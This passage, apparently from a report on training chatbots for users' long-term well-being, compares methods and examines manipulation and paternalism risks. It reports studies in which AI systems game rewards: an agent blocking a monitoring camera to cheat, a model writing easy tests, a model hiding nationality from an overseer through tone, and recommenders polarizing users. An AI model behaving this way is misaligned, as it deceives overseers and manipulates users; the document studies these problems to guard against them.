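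OpenAI also limits how far a model should act on its own idea of what is good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and that models should not pursue it autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result.

Written principles have some advantages over later ratings. A company can apply them to a new model immediately, and they can cover situations too rare to show up in a survey. Outsiders can also read them and object. But they account for long-term effects only as far as their writers and the model can foresee them. The model has to guess from one conversation what a person would endorse on reflection, and nothing in the procedure corrects a wrong guess.

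Principles can also be least informative in hard cases, where they matter most. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in such cases. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match its constitution.

Long studies may be more useful for testing principles than for scoring replies. A company could use the six-month protocol to compare two versions of a chatbot that differ in one principle, such as whether to suggest other sources of support. From even a few such studies a year, the company would learn whether its main assumptions about users' interests were right.

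### The methods compared

| Method | Horizon reached | Source of the welfare judgment | Evidence from real users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation (Liang and colleagues) | The simulated result of one decision | A simulated customer who knows the result | 200 people, about five minutes each | Depends on the simulator's accuracy |
| Rest-of-conversation reward (Wu and colleagues) | Up to three more turns | A task score and a language model | 201 people, one session each | Ignores everything after the conversation |
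| Delayed user judgments | Weeks or months | The user | No published training results found | Few answers, and users can misjudge the cause |
| Planning when not to help (Steyvers and Mayer) | A discounted series of decisions | Whether decisions are correct | None | Assumes how people react to advice, and ignores learning |
| Written principles (Askell and colleagues; OpenAI) | As far as the authors and model can foresee | The developer | Wide use, but unknown effects on later welfare | No outcome corrects a mistaken principle |

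The methods with the longest horizons have the least evidence from real users. A developer could still combine methods, for example by using principles to rule out harmful replies, simulation to compare the rest, and delayed judgments from a sample of users to check both.

### An optional mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional chatbot mode and want companies to train and test it for long-term well-being. They believe existing alignment approaches don't treat long-term well-being as a training target. They argue that a chatbot can be safe and sensitive about mental health and still aim for short-term approval.

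In their proposal, users would choose the chatbot's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's goals, and the user can overrule it. It should also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond by slowing down or suggesting other support.

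The training would combine several targets, including support, truthfulness and the user's agency, with firm limits on failures such as manipulation. Companies would contact willing users days or weeks later and use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. At first, they would use the answers only to evaluate the mode. They would train on the answers once researchers had shown them to be valid. Companies would also have to disclose what each mode is trained for and repeat the same tests after major updates.

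One objection is that such follow-up would be too noisy and too intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that it is difficult and say companies should collect as little data as possible, with consent. They reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives, without checking the long-term results. Their argument is a good reason to measure later outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because a noisy measure can help compare two chatbots and still be a poor reward.

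Another objection is that companies could get the same benefit more cheaply by changing the product instead of the training, for example with different instructions or a menu of roles. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep undermining such features. That is plausible, but with only instructions and teachers' notes, and no new training, GPT Tutor kept students from learning less. A developer could compare the two approaches by giving some users a coach made with instructions and others a coach trained on later outcomes.

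If the coaching mode is optional, people who only want working code don't have to use it, but it may miss those who would gain most from it. Someone who wants constant reassurance is unlikely to choose a coach, so the follow-up answers would come mainly from people who like being challenged. A developer who trained on those answers would learn how to help people who had already asked for frankness.

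## Could longer-horizon training make assistants manipulative or paternalistic?

If a company trains a chatbot on what users report months later, the chatbot can earn better reports either by helping people get what they want or by changing what they want. Someone who hoped to repair a friendship might be content six months later because the friendship recovered, or because the chatbot persuaded them that repairing it wasn't worth the effort, and training on their survey score would reward the chatbot equally in both cases.

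This objection applies to proposals, like the one in *Long-term Measurements* (2026), to use long-term measurements of users, including signs of lost skill, as rewards or constraints in training. Chatbots can already learn to manipulate people from immediate ratings. Training over a longer horizon also reinforces gradual changes in users that increase the reward only later.

### A preference that pays off next week

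Suppose a novelist shows a chatbot one chapter a week for two weeks and rates each reply out of ten. She wants tough criticism, which is hard to do well. In the first week, the chatbot can either criticize the chapter or tell her that criticism kills creativity. She likes being told this slightly less than being criticized, but it leaves her wanting praise, which is easy to supply.

| First reply | Rating in week 1 | Rating in week 2 | Total |
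|---|---|---|---|
| Criticizes the chapter | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Talks her out of wanting criticism | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Training to maximize the total rating rewards changing her mind. A one-step learner compares only the first ratings, 6 and 5, so it has no incentive to change her mind. If the developer multiplies the second rating by a discount factor γ, changing her mind still gives the higher total whenever γ is above one-third. Her rating of 9 is sincere, so checking the ratings for honesty wouldn't reveal the problem.

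A one-step learner is safe here only because the reply that changes her mind loses a point in the first week. If she had rated that reply a 7, the one-step learner would have chosen it too. A short horizon removes the reward for influencing users now to get higher ratings later, but it still rewards manipulation that pleases them immediately.

A longer horizon can also discourage some manipulation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users trust the service less. A system will choose clickbait if it optimizes only one step ahead, but not if it also counts the later loss of trust. This problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

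But Carroll and colleagues also prove that a system with a long enough horizon will gain from changing the user's preferences in a simple class of cases. In these cases, the user has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after switching, the system maximizes the ratings the user gives at each moment, and the user gives a higher average reward after the switch than they ever could before it.

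### Which version of the user should count?

Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward depend on θ (theta), the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The developer then has to decide whose judgment to use at each step t. Three natural choices are:

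- current preferences: add up R(θ at time t)
- later preferences: add up R(θ at the end)
- initial preferences: add up R(θ at the start)

In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates further exposure +100. If each round is judged by the preferences Bob holds at the time, three rounds score −100 + 100 + 100, or 100, which beats leaving him alone. If exposure is judged by his final preferences, even one round is worthwhile, because he is a believer by then.

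Serving a user's initial preferences would protect him from being drawn into conspiracy theories only if he starts as a skeptic. If he starts as a believer, then by that standard the AI should keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could similarly reinforce unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Initial preferences can even give the AI a reason to change someone. For example, a man who longs to be a poet may hate the life once he has it, and an AI that serves only his original ambition will keep him in it.

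Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and each has a serious flaw:

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Rewards any change that the changed user approves of |
| The user at the start | Can block a legitimate change of mind |
| The user as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
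| The user at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| The user now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| One version of the user that the developer considers right | The developer has to choose that version |
| Every possible version of the user, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |

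Asking users a month later whether they would want the same advice again can reward a chatbot for persuading them that bad advice was good.

Serving old preferences is a practical problem too. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which users' preferences changed. The users never stated their new preferences, so the models had to infer them from life events. All 25 chose an outdated preference more often than random mistakes would explain. For example, a chatbot might keep recommending late-night concerts to someone who has mentioned having a baby.

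The mathematics can't distinguish manipulation from education. Bob's numbers would also fit a student who hates geometry until a good teacher wins her over, and few people would object to that. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective gives the right answer in every case, even when the developer knows exactly how preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without one.

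### Recommenders that change their audience

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users. Their simulated news service showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earned a point for each click. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

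The recommender learned to exploit this rule. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter, although the user rarely clicked on them, and mostly left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, because the rule didn't affect them.

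This could increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones would therefore lose about 2.4 clicks. If those articles raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the simulation's limit of 75%, the recommender would gain about 5.3 clicks over the last 15 articles.

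A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. This suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out deliberate polarization, though the random articles would have polarized some users too. The simulation shows that an algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but not how often real recommenders find one.

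A recommender can also improve its score by changing who uses it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news service whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them and drifted away if they disliked it. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click. When the researchers regularly replaced the worst fifth of the recommenders with copies of the best fifth, predictions improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.

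A chatbot's average welfare score could rise in the same way if unhappy users left, which is another reason for the six-month protocol to survey former users too.

### Foresight without planning

The main reply to the objection is that a developer can reward good long-term effects without letting training search for ways to produce them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer predicts how useful the AI's action will be later and adds that judgment to the immediate reward. Training then looks only at the current step:

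ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

In the novelist's case, an overseer might add 2 points for useful criticism and subtract 3 for talking her out of wanting it. The first-week totals are then 8 for criticism and 2 for talking her out of it, so training favors criticism without using her later rating of 9.

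Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same reward for each step:

- **Writing code:** a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.
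- **Judging loans:** a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. Ordinary training led the model to smuggle nationality through in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.
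- **Pushing boxes:** an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two. MONA taught it to push in one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's data for a version of the box task that used a neural network. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

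Despite these results, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn a high reward by itself. The AI also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's immediate judgment.

MONA lowers performance because the AI learns only strategies that the overseer can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It made a move that top players first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

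This drawback is serious for user welfare. If overseers don't foresee that a style of reply will leave people lonelier after six months, they won't penalize it. A developer could instead base approval on what happened to users, but that can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The model in training soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through its tone.

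Training a reward model to predict users' later ratings carries a similar risk. In the novelist's case, an accurate predictor of the two-week total would score the replies at 12 and 14. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to change her mind, even though it was optimizing one reply at a time. Optimizing this way protects her only if the overseer judges whether the change is good for her, rather than just predicting her satisfaction.

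Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the box task with learned models that predicted whether an action would lead to cheating. With the best of them, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate mainly to too little training, since that run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with around a million in the original work. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had learned so little.

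It would be safer to use later outcomes to teach overseers what helps or harms users than to train on those outcomes directly. Trials have shown that flattery makes people less willing to apologize after a quarrel. An overseer who knows this can rate flattering responses lower for a reason that other people can examine. This approach is slower, and it misses benefits that nobody can explain.

### Using long-run data only to choose releases

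A company could also keep long-run data out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished versions. Training then wouldn't reward the chatbot for what users report six months later, but the company could still withdraw a version that harms them.

Repeated selection can bring the incentive back, though. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent could gain half a point immediately but lose a full point in the next round. A learner that ignores the future should take the half point, and ordinary one-step learners did. When the researchers repeatedly copied the most successful agents in large groups, the agents often learned to give up the half point for the later benefit, even though the rewards for individual agents hadn't changed.

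The strength of this effect depends on how strongly the company selects among versions of the chatbot. Suppose versions differ at random in how satisfied users say they are, partly because some versions lower users' expectations. The better of two versions can be expected to score about 0.56 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 above. Rejecting an occasional harmful release therefore creates far less pressure toward manipulation than repeatedly building on the best of many candidates.

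Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Even without selection, one standard algorithm that should have ignored the future failed the test in three of five runs. Developers therefore need to check that a supposedly short-sighted system behaves that way.

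The protocol's skill tests also help guard against manipulation, because an assistant that talked the novelist out of wanting criticism would improve her satisfaction score without helping her find the weak scene in a chapter.

### Whose idea of a good life?

Even a chatbot that never manipulates people could be paternalistic if it overrides their wishes for their own good. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If it refuses, it respects her earlier plan but overrides what she wants now. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes this kind of conflict as a trade-off between present and future selves, and raises the question of how much weight each should get.

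*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a flourishing life: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination. The answer affects how a chatbot handles ordinary requests. If a man asks for a eulogy the night before his father's funeral, a chatbot trained to preserve people's writing skills might offer him hints, while one trained to improve his mood might write the whole speech. He may just want help with a draft, not a lesson or cheering up.

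The case for respecting an adult's choice to be comforted or to delegate is strong when they understand what they are giving up, can change their mind later and would bear most of any harm themselves. A grieving person who wants sympathy for an evening meets these conditions, as does a shop owner who never wants to learn spreadsheet formulas. The case is weaker when the choice rests on a false belief that the chatbot has confirmed, or when it also harms someone else, as when flattery keeps a woman from apologizing to her sister.

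Frankness is also less paternalistic than refusal. A chatbot that tells the woman her sister had reason to be hurt gives her information and leaves the decision to her. Anderson and colleagues note that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, so it may fail to help the user. They suggest that a chatbot start with a gentle prompt, move to a direct challenge, and recommend outside help only when the stakes are higher.

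Cultural differences make a single definition of welfare harder to defend. Taking a job far from aging parents might raise someone's score on a scale that stresses independence but lower it on one that stresses family duty. Several of the largest chatbot trials recruited only British or American adults, so their results may not hold elsewhere. Running the six-month protocol separately in ten countries would require about 64,000 participants still enrolled at the end, which a large company could manage. This would show how effects differ by country, but not which scale each country should use.

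### Watching people in order to help them

A company that trains a chatbot on users' later welfare has to learn about their lives outside the conversation. To respond to lost sleep, for example, the chatbot must infer from the content or timing of messages that someone isn't sleeping. Conversations also contain details about other people, such as a user's sister, who never agreed to take part.

The same information can make manipulation easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model could use its knowledge of a user's values and emotional vulnerabilities to tailor its persuasion. It uses the term "preference laundering" for the process by which a system gradually builds its own objectives into what users want. Limiting what a company collects therefore protects people from manipulation as well as loss of privacy.

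Evaluation needs much less data than personalized training. The six-month study would follow only a small sample of users who had agreed to take part, whereas training a chatbot to improve each person's welfare would require continually collecting information about everyone who used that mode.

### Goals, hindsight and the right to leave

Companies could answer many of these concerns by letting users set their own goals, judge the results in hindsight and opt out. Setting goals answers much of the objection that companies impose their own idea of a good life. The novelist can ask for tough criticism, and the man writing a eulogy can ask for just a draft. But goals go out of date, and a chatbot that enforces them too firmly will treat people as Alice's assistant might treat her. Companies could ask users to renew their goals every few months and let them make exceptions at any time.

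Hindsight lets people correct a chatbot's guess about what was good for them, but the chatbot may have influenced that later judgment too. The novelist may sincerely approve of having lost interest in criticism. A developer could compare her later judgment with the goals she set at the start and reward only outcomes that satisfy both. That would protect her, but the chatbot would also get no reward for helping someone discover a better goal. When the two conflict, the developer could instead have a person review the case, with the user's consent, and keep it out of training.

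The right to opt out protects people who dislike being challenged or followed up, especially if the ordinary chatbot remains just as good. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people, and they want companies to audit these choices. Opting out doesn't protect the sister, and it gives less protection to people the chatbot has already changed, because they may no longer see a reason to leave.

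The hardest cases are those in which a chatbot gradually changes someone and the person is glad of it. Neither the person's earlier goals nor their later approval can show whether the change was legitimate. A reviewer would have to look at how the change happened, including whether the chatbot gave true reasons, mentioned the alternatives and left the person free to disagree.
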